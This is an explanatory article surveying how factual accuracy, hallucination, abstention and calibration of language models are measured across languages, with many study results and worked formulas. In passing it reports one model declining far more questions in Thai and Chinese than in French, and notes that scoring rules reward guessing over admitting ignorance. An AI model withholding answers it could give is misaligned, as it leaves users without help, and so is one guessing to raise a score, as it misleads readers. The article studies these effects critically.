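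Studies also differ in how they treat a correct answer in the wrong language. *XRAG* (2025), a test of question answering with retrieval, counts it as incorrect. *Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) removes such answers before scoring. If a model often answers Javanese questions in English, the first rule lowers its Javanese score, while the second bases the score on the few answers that remain.

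### When the reference article is too short

Chataigner and colleagues were among the first to compare hallucination rates across many languages. They had six models write biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, broke each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia. Apart from a penalty for very short biographies, the score is

score = facts that the article supports / all facts in the biography

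The researchers checked the biographies against the Wikipedia article in the same language. They also translated the biographies into English and checked the translations against the English article.

| Languages | Against English Wikipedia (%) | Against Wikipedia in the same language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| High-resource | 69.3 | 58.5 |
| Medium-resource | 61.3 | 47.8 |
| Low-resource | 47.6 | 44.4 |

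In both columns, scores are lower for languages with less text online, which was the usual finding for years. But medium-resource languages such as Persian and Hindi lose 13.5 points when the same model outputs are checked against a different reference.

A short reference article makes true statements look unsupported. Suppose a model writes a biography of a Nigerian novelist in Yorùbá containing ten facts, nine of them true. The English article contains eight of the true facts, and the Yorùbá article, only a few lines long, contains three. The biography scores 80 percent against the English article and 30 percent against the Yorùbá one, though its real accuracy is 90 percent. The 30-language study has the same weakness because it used only the opening section of each article and counted claims that the reference can't confirm as hallucinations.

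*Multi-FAct* (2024) found that the error in such scores falls steadily as the reference article gets longer. Combining articles from several Wikipedias helped, but this can't help when a person has only one short article. The English Wikipedia is a reasonable substitute reference for the 485 people in the biography study, who all have articles in all 19 languages and many of whom are American. It would work much less well for a local official in Ibadan.

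Thin articles can't be the whole explanation, because they should cause the largest loss in the low-resource group, which has the smallest loss of the non-English groups. For the second column, Mistral also had to read the text in its original language, and it may have judged Swahili or Javanese more leniently than Persian. Few Malay and Javanese biographies passed the language check. The reference may also be wrong. A program that relied on the Greenlandic page giving Canada's population as 41 would mark the correct figure as a hallucination.

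### Testing whether a source supports an answer

A test of attribution avoids some of these problems because it measures only whether a given source supports a given statement. The usual definition comes from the Attributable to Identified Sources framework. A rater first checks that the question and answer are understandable, then decides whether the source supports the answer.

For responses with several citations, researchers often report citation precision and citation recall. Precision is roughly the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to, and recall is the share of statements that have such support. If a response has five statements and four citations, and three of the citations each support a different statement, its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/5. According to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), most researchers use inference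 models to judge whether a citation supports a statement. Ki and colleagues used a different test, in which a model had to pick out the document that supported a sentence.

In another language, the rater may be unable to read the source. Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, compared two solutions:

- **Judging in the query language.** Google Translate puts any foreign passages into the language of the question, and speakers of that language decide. This is close to what a user would see.
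- **Judging in English.** Google Translate puts the question, the answer and the passages into English. English-speaking raters are easier to hire.

The two methods gave different results for 4.1 to 10.5 percent of the items, depending on the language. Translation didn't seem to be the main cause. In four of the five languages, disagreement was no higher for translated passages, and the researchers found no case caused by a translation error. Some of the disagreement came from the raters' backgrounds. For example, the answer to a question about how many countries there are in the United States was "50", and the passage said that the country has 50 states. English-speaking raters accepted the passage as support, but Telugu-speaking raters did not, and they were arguably right, since a state isn't a country.

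Translating answers into English before judging them is reasonable for languages that translation programs handle well. It would work poorly for Dinka or Kanuri, because models have invented entire passages when translating them into English.

### Correct answers without support

Muller and colleagues used these ratings to test CORA, a system that searched Wikipedia in many languages and wrote a short answer from the passages it found. They expected those passages to support nearly all of its correct answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters, judging in the query language, found to be supported by at least one passage. "Correct" means an exact match with the answer key.

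| Language | Correct answers with support | All answers with support |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 93.1 | 31.7 |
| Finnish | 80.4 | 50.9 |
| Russian | 67.5 | 40.9 |
| Bengali | 67.3 | 45.6 |
| Japanese | 53.1 | 37.3 |

In Japanese, 47 percent of CORA's correct answers were not supported by anything it had retrieved. Some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others were plausible inferences from an incomplete passage. For example, when a Bengali question asked for the mother tongue of the Marma people, CORA correctly answered "Burmese", but the passage was about the Burmese language and never mentioned the Marma. Scoring only correctness would have missed these cases, and a user who checked the source would have found nothing to confirm the answer.

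The answer key was also too strict in places. Among the answers that didn't match it, 40.5 percent of the Bengali ones and 19.2 percent of the Telugu ones had support in a passage. One reason for the mismatches was different units, such as "crore" for ten million.

English passages helped surprisingly little, providing the only support for 4.0 percent of answers in Finnish and 0.3 percent in Telugu. CORA is small by current standards, so these figures are a starting point for later work, not an estimate for today's search products.

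The researchers also tested automatic raters. Google's PaLM 2, after training on 250 rated examples, matched the human verdict on 92 to 96 percent of items in the five languages. Simply checking whether the answer appears in the passage matched it on 86 to 90 percent, so the model's advantage was smaller than its score alone suggests. This check is unusually easy with short answers and can't be applied in the same way to a paragraph that combines several claims.

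### Reports with citations in four languages

A larger test of cited text took place in 2025 at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series for search systems. Systems received a request in English and wrote a short English report from a collection of news articles, with about a million each in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). In an earlier version of the task, each report drew on documents in only one language (*Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track*, 2025).

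At this stage, assessors read the cited articles in their original languages. For every sentence in a report, they decided whether each article it cited fully supported it, partly supported it or didn't support it. A sentence passed only if all the articles it cited fully supported it.

The organizers also scored the same reports automatically, using a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For the multilingual system that the assessors rated highest, 93.4 percent of sentences were scored as supported by the automatic method and 64.3 percent by the assessors. For an English-only system, the figures were 97.1 percent and 47.5 percent. The two methods agreed more closely on how the systems ranked. Their Kendall rank correlation for sentence support was 0.663, which means that they agreed on the better of two systems about 83 percent of the time.

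The "human" scores are partly automatic too. Because of an error in sending out the work, the assessors made only 17,071 of the 25,032 judgments needed. GPT-5 Mini made the rest, and Lawrie and colleagues describe it as very strict. If the missing judgments were spread evenly and GPT-5 Mini had rejected every sentence, the best system's support rate among the human judgments would be 64.3 / 0.682 = 94 percent, about the same as its automatic score. GPT-5 Mini can't have been quite that strict, because in a check on 1,000 pairs its precision was 0.815 and its recall 0.814. Still, some of the apparent gap between the human and automatic scores may come from differences between GPT-5 Mini and the program that produced the automatic scores.

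This uncertainty makes it hard to accept the organizers' conclusion that citation accuracy "is quickly becoming a solved problem" for systems with reasonable checks. The conclusion may be true if the automatic scores are right, but by the published human scores, more than a third of the sentences in even the best reports lacked full support. Support scores also don't measure usefulness, since the English-only system that scored 97.1 percent covered none of the facts the assessors wanted in a report.

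None of the four languages is low-resource, and the 2026 version of the task replaces Arabic with Spanish. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) gives some idea of the effect of harder-to-read evidence. When it translated the documents that research agents search, citation precision and recall both fell. Even when the agents received all the evidence they needed, their answers were less accurate than with the original documents.

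### Automatic judges in low-resource languages

Most of these studies use a language model as the judge, but a model that writes poor Yorùbá may also read it poorly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used such judges in multilingual work. In 23 of them, the researchers had compared the judge with people or with known answers in at least one language, but often not in the language where a check was most needed. One team built a judge for five languages and tested it only in English.

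Eight papers reported no direct check of the judge, and three of these covered low-resource languages. In one, GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored answers in Yorùbá, and no Yorùbá speaker checked their scores. The risk of wrong scores is smaller in a test like NaijaFacts, where the judge mostly had to compare two numbers. The only languages of sub-Saharan Africa in any of the 33 papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá.

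The review also gathers evidence that reliability varies by language. One study measured how consistent judges were across 25 languages and got an average kappa of about 0.3. Kappa is agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If half of all verdicts are "good" and half "bad", chance agreement is 50 percent, and a kappa of 0.3 means the verdicts agreed 65 percent of the time. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, and larger judges weren't reliably better.

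Another study compared GPT-4's scores with human scores in nine languages. When people disagreed about an answer, GPT-4 tended toward the higher score, especially in languages with fewer resources or a non-Latin script. This leniency makes models look better in those languages than they are. The false alarms that Thoresen and Smart worry about make models look worse. Two teams could therefore test the same model in the same language and reach opposite conclusions because one used a lenient judge and the other used a detector prone to false alarms.

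Agreement between two models judging the same text doesn't reliably show that they are right. *ORBIT* (2026) used machine-translated claims in languages including Welsh and Māori, and took close agreement between two judges as a sign that the translations had kept their meaning. But two judges could agree on every sentence while misreading 20 percent of them in the same way. Models that learned from much the same small body of Māori text could well share mistakes. The judges in *ORBIT* could compare each translation with the English original, which is easier than judging a Māori text alone.

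*AfrIFact* (2026) gave models claims in ten African languages, along with the evidence needed to check them, and found that the models couldn't reliably fact-check the claims. This weakness is partly fixable, since a few worked examples in the prompt improved one model's performance by up to 43 percent, and training on the task improved accuracy by up to 26 percent.

### Detectors that look inside the model

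Researchers can also use detectors to look for signs of error in the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four models factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. One 70-billion-parameter model correctly named the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German, but named other places in Hindi and Bengali. The models often lost several times as much accuracy as the detectors did between English and the languages with less text.

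This result is encouraging, but the detectors needed training examples in the language itself, and those trained only on English transferred poorly. For a language like Yorùbá, somebody would still have to collect questions and mark the answers. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which also uses hidden states, reports scores of 98.4 in English and 96.2 in French with one model, but performed worst in Amharic.

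Marking answers is also less accurate outside English. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, letter for letter. When they checked this rule by hand, it was right more than 95 percent of the time in English and more than 88 percent in the other languages. Names are one likely reason, since a foreign name can have several reasonable spellings in Hindi or Bengali. A few percentage points of any difference between languages measured this way could therefore come from the marking.

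### What a human check costs

Some tests are built to evaluate automatic judges. In *MEMERAG*, Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) started from questions that people had asked in their own languages, because translated questions miss cultural nuances. They had models answer the questions with retrieval, then paid experts to label whether each answer was faithful and relevant. Anyone can compare an automatic judge's labels with the experts' labels.

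A basic check can be small. If a Yorùbá speaker reviews 100 of a judge's verdicts and agrees with 80, the judge's real accuracy is probably between 72 and 88 percent. That is too imprecise to detect a two-point difference between languages, but it is enough to identify a judge that is close to guessing.

Cost helps explain why researchers often skip human labeling. Ul Islam and colleagues paid about $77 per language for GPT-4's labels and $4,581 for human labels in five languages, or about $916 each. Even in languages as widely spoken as Arabic and Russian, they struggled to find annotators, and most of those who passed the trial left because the work was too demanding.

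## Confidence and declining to answer

Like many factual tests, NaijaFacts gives no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", which rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, a model whose best answer has probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. On average, then, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better if the guess has any chance of being right. Developers who train or choose models by such a score will tend to end up with models that guess.

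### When answering is worth the risk

A penalty for mistakes changes the incentive. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used a rule with a threshold, τ, between 0 and 1:

- a correct answer earns 1 − τ
- a wrong answer loses τ
- an abstention earns 0

The average score for answering is therefore

p × (1 − τ) − (1 − p) × τ = p − τ

so answering pays only when p is greater than τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, which cancels out between five and six correct answers. If a model has a 60 percent chance of being right that Nigeria's birth rate was 4.8, answering scores 0.60 − 0.85 = −0.25 on average, and the model should abstain. At 90 percent, answering scores +0.05. On Nigerian questions in Yorùbá, where average accuracy was 11.2 percent, a model that always answered would score −0.74 per question.

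A less precise answer is sometimes better than a precise answer or no answer. A model might have a 60 percent chance of being right if it answers "4.8" but a 95 percent chance if it answers "between 4 and 6", which meets the confidence threshold for answering and still gives the user some information.

The rule only helps if the system can estimate p. Terven and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with Qwen3-14B on English trivia questions, without search. In the simpler one, the model receives its own answer and assigns probabilities to the words "True" and "False". If z is the logarithm of the ratio between them, the estimate is

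p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β))

The researchers chose α and β to fit 500 questions with known answers. In the other method, they trained a separate copy of the model, called a selector, on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong.

On TriviaQA, averaged over two thresholds, the selector answered 30.9 percent of the questions and got 14.5 percent of those wrong, while the simpler filter answered 20.2 percent and got 23.0 percent of those wrong. On another English test, NQ-Open, the selector also beat the filter but scored worse than a system that never answers. Some of that shortfall may come from strict marking, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. But both methods had been fitted on TriviaQA, so a fit from one set of English questions may not work even on another. It would be risky to rely on such a fit in Yorùbá, where somebody would first have to write and mark hundreds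 of questions.

### Questions from native speakers in 11 language groups

In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted abstentions separately from wrong answers. Native speakers used local sources to write 1,064 questions about history, beliefs, customs, language and cultural products. The language groups are English, Chinese, Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Korean, French, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian and Spanish. Each question has one short answer that doesn't change over time. The researchers asked 21 models every question five times, in its original language and without answer options.

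The table shows percentages for five of the models.

| Model | Correct | Non-answers | Wrong | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 52.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 49.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 65.3 | 26.2 |

GPT-5.5 almost always answered and gave twice as many wrong answers as Claude Opus 4.7. It also gave more correct answers, so Claude probably declined to answer some questions it would have gotten right.

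Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, including its own. People who checked 600 of its grades agreed with 98 percent of them, and it was about as accurate on its own answers as on those of two other models. They checked whether Gemini had identified correct answers, but not whether it had correctly told non-answers from wrong answers. A reply that only gives background counts as a non-answer, so the non-answer column includes some evasive replies as well as clear admissions of ignorance.

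The set includes none of the least-resourced languages. It leaves out Yorùbá, Hausa and Igbo, as well as Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Turkish. Differences in scores between languages cannot be attributed to the languages themselves, because each language has its own questions and some languages' questions are harder than others.

### How the F-score treats an abstention

Chen and colleagues ranked the models by an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For Claude Opus 4.7, the second share is 39.5 / (39.5 + 21.7) = 64.5 percent. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

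F = 2 × 39.5 × 64.5 / (39.5 + 64.5) = 49.0

For GPT-5.5, the shares are 55.1 and 56.1 percent, which give 55.6. The formula simplifies to

F = 2c / (1 + c + w)

where c is the share of correct answers and w the share of wrong ones, both as fractions. Turning an abstention into an answer adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises the score if p is greater than F / 2, so Claude Opus 4.7 would gain by guessing whenever it had more than about a 25 percent chance of being right.

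If the model answered every question it had skipped and got a quarter of them right, its correct answers would rise from 39.5 to 49.2 percent of all questions, and its wrong answers from 21.7 to 50.8 percent. The F-score would barely change, at 49.2, although users would see more than twice as many false answers. The F-score therefore discourages only the guesses that are least likely to be right.

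Under the threshold rule, a model's average score is c − τ(c + w), where c is the share of questions it answers correctly and w the share it answers wrongly. GPT-5.5 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.7 when τ is below about 0.42, and lower above that. At τ = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, Claude scores 0.09 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.06. At τ = 0.85, both would score higher if they never answered.

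Knowledge still matters more than caution in this comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on only 2.6 percent of the questions, but it scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 at every threshold where either model did better than it would have by abstaining on every question.

How often Claude declines to answer also seems to depend on the language. Its F-score was 68.9 in French but 16.9 in Thai and 11.3 in Chinese, where its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 51.0 and 43.9. The newer model is unlikely to have lost so much knowledge of just those cultures, so it probably declined to answer far more often in those languages. A Thai speaker may get no answer to a question that the older model would have answered correctly.

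### Ninety percent confident and usually wrong

A user could decide which answers to trust if a model stated its confidence accurately. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 70 percent confidence, about 70 are right.

Chen and colleagues asked models for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

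ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here n_k is the number of answers in bin k, n is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. It is 95 percent confident on average in 800 of them and gets 40 percent of those right, and 65 percent confident in the other 200 and gets 30 percent right. Its error is

0.8 × |40 − 95| + 0.2 × |30 − 65| = 44 + 7 = 51 percentage points

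Most models were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time when their stated confidence was above 90 percent. The calibration error was 39.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's calibration as reasonable, but its error was 34.1 points, large enough to mislead anyone who took its confidence scores literally.

Two features of the test may exaggerate the problem. The prompt described the model as a cultural expert with encyclopedic knowledge, which could raise its stated confidence, although the prompt also included a warning against overstating. The test makers also favored questions that are hard for models. They flagged questions that three models answered correctly too often, and human reviewers could then revise or replace them.

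Choosing hard questions can make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90 percent confidence and 900 are right. If a test keeps all 100 questions the model missed but only 100 that it got right, accuracy falls to 50 percent while confidence stays at 90. MSQA's selection was less drastic and relied on a few particular models, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the 20 to 50 percent figure applies to hard questions about local culture, not to confident answers in general.

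An inaccurate confidence score can still be useful if it ranks answers well. If answers with a score of 99 were right 80 percent of the time and those with a score of 91 only 20 percent, a developer could show just the first group. Calibration error doesn't measure how well scores rank answers. A model that gave 40 percent confidence for every answer and got 40 percent right would have no calibration error, but nobody could use its scores to decide which answers to trust.

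Poor calibration also makes honesty rules like OpenAI's less effective, because a model can report its confidence as instructed and still mislead the user.

### Asking again, translating and searching

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model does better with more attempts. They collected up to 32 answers to each question and calculated two scores. The best-of-N score counts a question as correct if any of the N answers is right, and the worst-of-N score only if all of them are. Gemini 3.1 Pro's best-of-N score was well above its accuracy on a single attempt, and the gap between the two scores widened as N grew. The researchers conclude that occasional success doesn't amount to stable knowledge.

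The conclusion is reasonable, but some of that gap is unavoidable. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 is

1 − 0.9^32 = 97 percent

A model that is right 90 percent of the time would give 32 correct answers in a row only 3 percent of the time. The best-of-N score also assumes that someone can recognize the correct answer among the 32, and a user who needs to ask usually can't.

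The researchers then translated the questions into English, added web search, or did both.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Original language | 21.1 |
| English translation | 25.5 |
| Original language with search | 25.9 |
| English translation with search | 25.8 |

Translation and search each helped a little, but using both was no better than search alone, perhaps because they helped with many of the same questions. An audit found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so the English web can't directly supply most of these facts. Translation may therefore have helped mainly by making the questions easier for the models to understand. In that case, the 4.4-point gain would come from better comprehension, and most of the remaining errors would come from missing knowledge.

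With search, GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 had answered 39.0 percent correctly in the main test, so scores from the two tests aren't comparable. Chen and colleagues blame poorly indexed local sources and models that fail to use what the search finds. They tested only one search system and couldn't connect Gemini 3.1 Pro to it, so their results are weak evidence on whether retrieval is a remedy.

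A small comparison in French suggests that local training data matters. CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters, answered 11 of the 84 French questions correctly (13.1 percent), while a general multilingual Qwen model of the same size answered 3 (3.6 percent). These counts are small, and the models differ in other ways too.

### Comparing answers across languages

A model's answers in several languages might reveal when it is unsure. Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, built a system that works as follows:

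1. A translation program puts a multiple-choice question into six other languages.
2. The model answers separately in each one.
3. The program translates the answers back into the user's language.
4. The system picks the answer most similar to the rest and calculates a confidence score from how closely the others match it.
5. If the score is below a cutoff, the system abstains.

The confidence score is the average similarity of the other answers to the chosen one, with any similarity above 0.8 multiplied by 1.5. Suppose the other five answers have similarities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. The first three count as 1.425, 1.35 and 1.35, and the average is 0.97. This is above a cutoff of 0.7, so the system answers. If the similarities are 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.51 and the system declines to answer. The score can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability.

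Duwal tested five models with up to 27 billion parameters on 200 questions from translated versions of MMLU. The table compares the best score in each language with and without the method.

| Language | Without | With | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 24.5 | 42.0 | +71.2 |
| Indonesian | 43.5 | 52.8 | +21.4 |
| Swahili | 28.5 | 34.2 | +20.1 |
| English | 62.0 | 71.6 | +15.5 |
| Japanese | 51.5 | 45.5 | −11.6 |
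| Yorùbá | 39.0 | 29.4 | −24.6 |

The scores "with" the method multiply the share of good decisions (answering correctly or abstaining from a wrong answer) by the share of questions answered, so they are not plain accuracy. A weak model can raise its score on this measure by skipping questions at random. If a model that is right 24.5 percent of the time skipped a random 26 percent of the questions, its score would rise to 27.9. The Bengali result of 42.0 is much higher, so random skipping doesn't explain most of that gain. But the Bengali starting point was no better than guessing among four options, which makes a large relative gain easier. Random skipping would have lowered the Yorùbá score, which started at 39.0.

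Duwal suggests that poor translation caused the loss in Yorùbá. On a measure of similarity to human translations, the translation program scored 13.8 from English into Yorùbá and 37.9 from English into Swahili. There was also a loss in Japanese, which has plenty of text online, so translation may not be the only cause. Still, the method depends on machine translation, which tends to be worst in the languages that most need help.

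Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, instead had a model comment on its own answer in several related languages. Those comments can be wrong. In one example, the model correctly defined collective security in Chinese, then wrote a comment claiming that the answer was incorrect. The method therefore tries to work out when the comments are worth using:

1. The model judges its answer true or false three times without any comments.
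2. It writes three comments in each language and judges the answer again after each.
3. The system measures how far the first judgments are from an even split, and how far the comments in each language shift them.
4. If no language's comments shift the judgments by more than the first distance, the system ignores them and takes a majority vote of the first three judgments. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote of the judgments made with comments in all the languages.

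For example, suppose all three initial judgments are "true". If one of the three judgments made with comments in Hindi is "false", the shift is too small to count, but if two are "false", the system uses the comments.

The table shows the share of good decisions on translated MMLU questions, not adjusted for how many questions the model answers. The first group of languages is Chinese, Italian, Arabic and Indonesian, and the second is Bengali, Telugu, Nepali and Kannada.

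| Model | First group (%) | Second group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.8 | 68.7 |
| ChatGPT | 57.8 | 55.5 |
| Aya-13B | 52.9 | 56.1 |

The method beat the strongest alternative in four of six combinations of model and test, and Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 3.5 percent. With GPT-4o, its decisions about whether to answer were right 74.0 percent of the time in Bengali and about 67 percent in Kannada. But for ChatGPT in the second group, asking the model for its confidence worked better than the method, at 59.6 percent. Even that score isn't very informative, because a model that is right 40 percent of the time can score 60 percent by never answering.

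On a test of commonsense reasoning, GPT-4o made good decisions more often with comments in related languages (75.4 percent of the time) than with comments in random ones (72.2 percent). Neither method has been shown to work reliably in a language with as little text as Yorùbá, and both require many calls to a model for each question.

### When all the answers share an English error

As with translated web pages, agreement across languages is good evidence only if each answer could have been wrong independently. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of error in each of five languages. If the errors are independent, all five answers will be wrong about 0.24 percent of the time (0.3^5), and they would agree only if they were also wrong in the same way. If all five answers depend on one claim learned from English text, they will all be wrong 30 percent of the time.

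A model that learned the false Macrotrends figure from English pages may answer the Yorùbá user's question about Nigeria's birth rate with 5.1 in Yorùbá, Hausa, Swahili, French and English. Duwal's system would treat this as near-perfect agreement and show the answer with high confidence. Another model may have learned the correct official figure, 4.8, but misread the question in two of the languages, and the system might then abstain.

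Terven and colleagues note that any check that relies on agreement can miss consistent errors. Asking in more languages doesn't solve this if the model draws on the same English text each time. Comparing the answers with a local source would give better evidence, since that source could contradict all of them.

A vote across languages can also reject a correct answer. A model that learned a local custom only from Bengali text may answer correctly in Bengali but give a more familiar, wrong answer in every other language. In Duwal's main setup, a Bengali question goes to the model only in other languages, so the vote doesn't include a Bengali answer at all. The test questions didn't expose this weakness because they came from translated English exams rather than local sources.

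### Do readers notice the errors?

If a model answers when it should decline, the reader has to catch the error. Fluent writing seems to make this harder. According to *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a page about research at Radboud University in the Netherlands, users rated an eloquent system that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information.

Users may have noticed the errors and marked the eloquent system down for them, but marked it up by as much for its style. Radboud's summary doesn't mention any low-resource language, so the result is at most indirect evidence about readers of Yorùbá or Twi.

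*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports research from Penn State and the University of Georgia on conversational style. People usually have some doubts about machines because they think machines lack human intuition. The more conversational the chatbot was, the less these doubts affected users, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers also found that tools for verifying an answer can make users more skeptical.

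Such tools may help less in a language with little text, because there may be nothing in that language to check the answer against.

Readers of low-resource languages may also see more awkward writing than English readers do. This could make them more cautious, but awkward writing is an unreliable sign of error. For example, a reader who judged N-ATLaS by its style would have trusted its Igbo answers more than its Yorùbá ones, even though the Yorùbá answers were right more often.

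How easily readers notice an error probably depends on what they already know. In MSQA, 47.3 percent of wrong answers confused one custom, belief or symbol with another, often a similar one. Someone who grew up with the custom might spot the mistake at once, however well the model writes. But hardly anyone could tell from experience that Nigeria's birth rate was 4.8 and not 5.3.

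## What reduces these failures

Readers often can't catch false answers, so preventing them is mostly up to developers. Developers can train the model differently, let it search in more languages, connect it to a database of facts, or show users where an answer came from.

### Training a model to answer through English

A model that has learned a fact in English may still fail to state it in Tamil. *CCL-XCoT* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two stages of extra training reduce this effect in two small models, Gemma-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

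The first stage aligns the languages. The model processes an English sentence and several sentences in Chinese, Malay or Tamil, one of which is its translation. Training pushes the hidden state of the English sentence toward that of its translation and away from the others. The error for one sentence is

−log( e^(s/τ) / Σ e^(s_j/τ) )

where s is the similarity to the true translation, the sum covers all the candidate sentences, and τ controls how heavily near misses count. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there are three Tamil candidates. If the true translation has a similarity of 0.8 and the others 0.6 and 0.5, the error is 0.17. If the true translation has 0.6 and a wrong sentence has 0.8, the error is 2.17. The researchers used 100,000 sentence pairs for each language, followed by 10,000 pairs of paragraphs. The models also kept practicing ordinary text prediction so that they wouldn't forget what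 they had already learned.

In the second stage, the model learns from 3,000 worked examples per language to reason about the question in English, write a short English answer, and then answer in the language of the question.

The researchers taught the models about Singaporean culture in English only, then asked them 500 questions in the other three languages. An answer passed if language experts found it complete and free of factual errors. The table shows the percentage of Gemma-7B's answers that passed.

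| Method | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| English facts only | 9 | 16 | 1 |
| English facts and retrieval | 53 | 50 | 30 |
| English facts and English reasoning | 48 | 55 | 38 |
| English facts, alignment and English reasoning | 71 | 66 | 60 |

With both stages, Llama reached 74 percent in Chinese, 63 percent in Malay and 55 percent in Tamil. The paper's headline figure, a reduction in hallucination of up to 62 percent, is the 62-point rise in Gemma's Chinese score. Incomplete answers also counted as failures, so the 1 percent score in Tamil doesn't mean that 99 percent of answers contained a false claim. More than 90 percent of the failed Tamil answers were unrelated to the question, so much of the improvement came from keeping the model on topic.

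The method can't supply a fact that the model never learned in English. Even with both stages, the models got years and road names wrong, and a birth rate is the same kind of detail. Because the method draws on English knowledge, it would also lead to more answers based on English sources, and users wouldn't know this unless the system told them.

### How much does a fact in one language help another?

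Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, give a reason to doubt that alignment alone transfers many facts. They trained models from scratch and added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language, then fitted

accuracy in Arabic = α + β_A × (times seen in Arabic) + β_E × (times seen in English)

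The ratio β_E / β_A measures how much an English appearance helps compared with an Arabic one. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9 percent for a model with 360 million parameters, so a thousand appearances in one language helped about as much as nine in the other. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it was 5.9 percent. Aligning the smaller model's hidden states during training raised its ratio only to 2.5 percent.

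The two studies are compatible. Zheng and colleagues aligned models after their main training, and a model that answers in English first doesn't need to have learned the fact in Tamil. Alignment may mainly have helped the model understand the question.

Gaber and colleagues got better results by replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent while keeping the Arabic word order. This raised the small model's figure to 12.6 percent, and doing the same with Russian raised it from 1.9 to 23.3 percent. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters didn't help, which suggests that Yorùbá gains little from sharing most of its alphabet with English. Replacing words also requires a very large dictionary. The Arabic one covered 99.7 percent of the words in the training text, and developers may struggle to find one that complete for a low-resource language.

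### Adding local text and official records

If a model lacks a fact in every language, developers have to add the fact. Extra text in a language may improve the model's writing without supplying that fact. *BYOL* (2026), for example, describes a training mixture for Māori and for Chichewa, a language of Malawi. It combines equal amounts of cleaned-up text in the target language, English text, and English text translated into the target language. Two thirds of the material comes from English, so it would probably teach the model more about writing Chichewa than about Malawi.

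Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of gain in five models that developers had adapted to one language. The table compares each model with the average general-purpose model, using the gaps described earlier. A positive number in the first column means the adapted model depends less on English in general, and a positive number in the second means the local language has a larger advantage on local questions.

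| Adapted model | Change in global gap | Change in knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|
| Krikri (Greek) | +0.33 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi (Greek) | +0.30 | +0.44 |
| Bielik (Polish) | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| PersianMind (Persian) | +0.34 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2 (Arabic) | +0.52 | −0.16 |

They infer that adaptation added cultural knowledge in Greek and Polish but mainly improved language skills in Persian and Arabic. This inference is shaky because the knowledge gap is a difference between two languages, not a count of the facts a model knows. A model that learned a Greek custom and could describe it equally well in English would show no gain. N-ATLaS is a clearer case of fluency without factual knowledge, since its Igbo is rated well but is less accurate.

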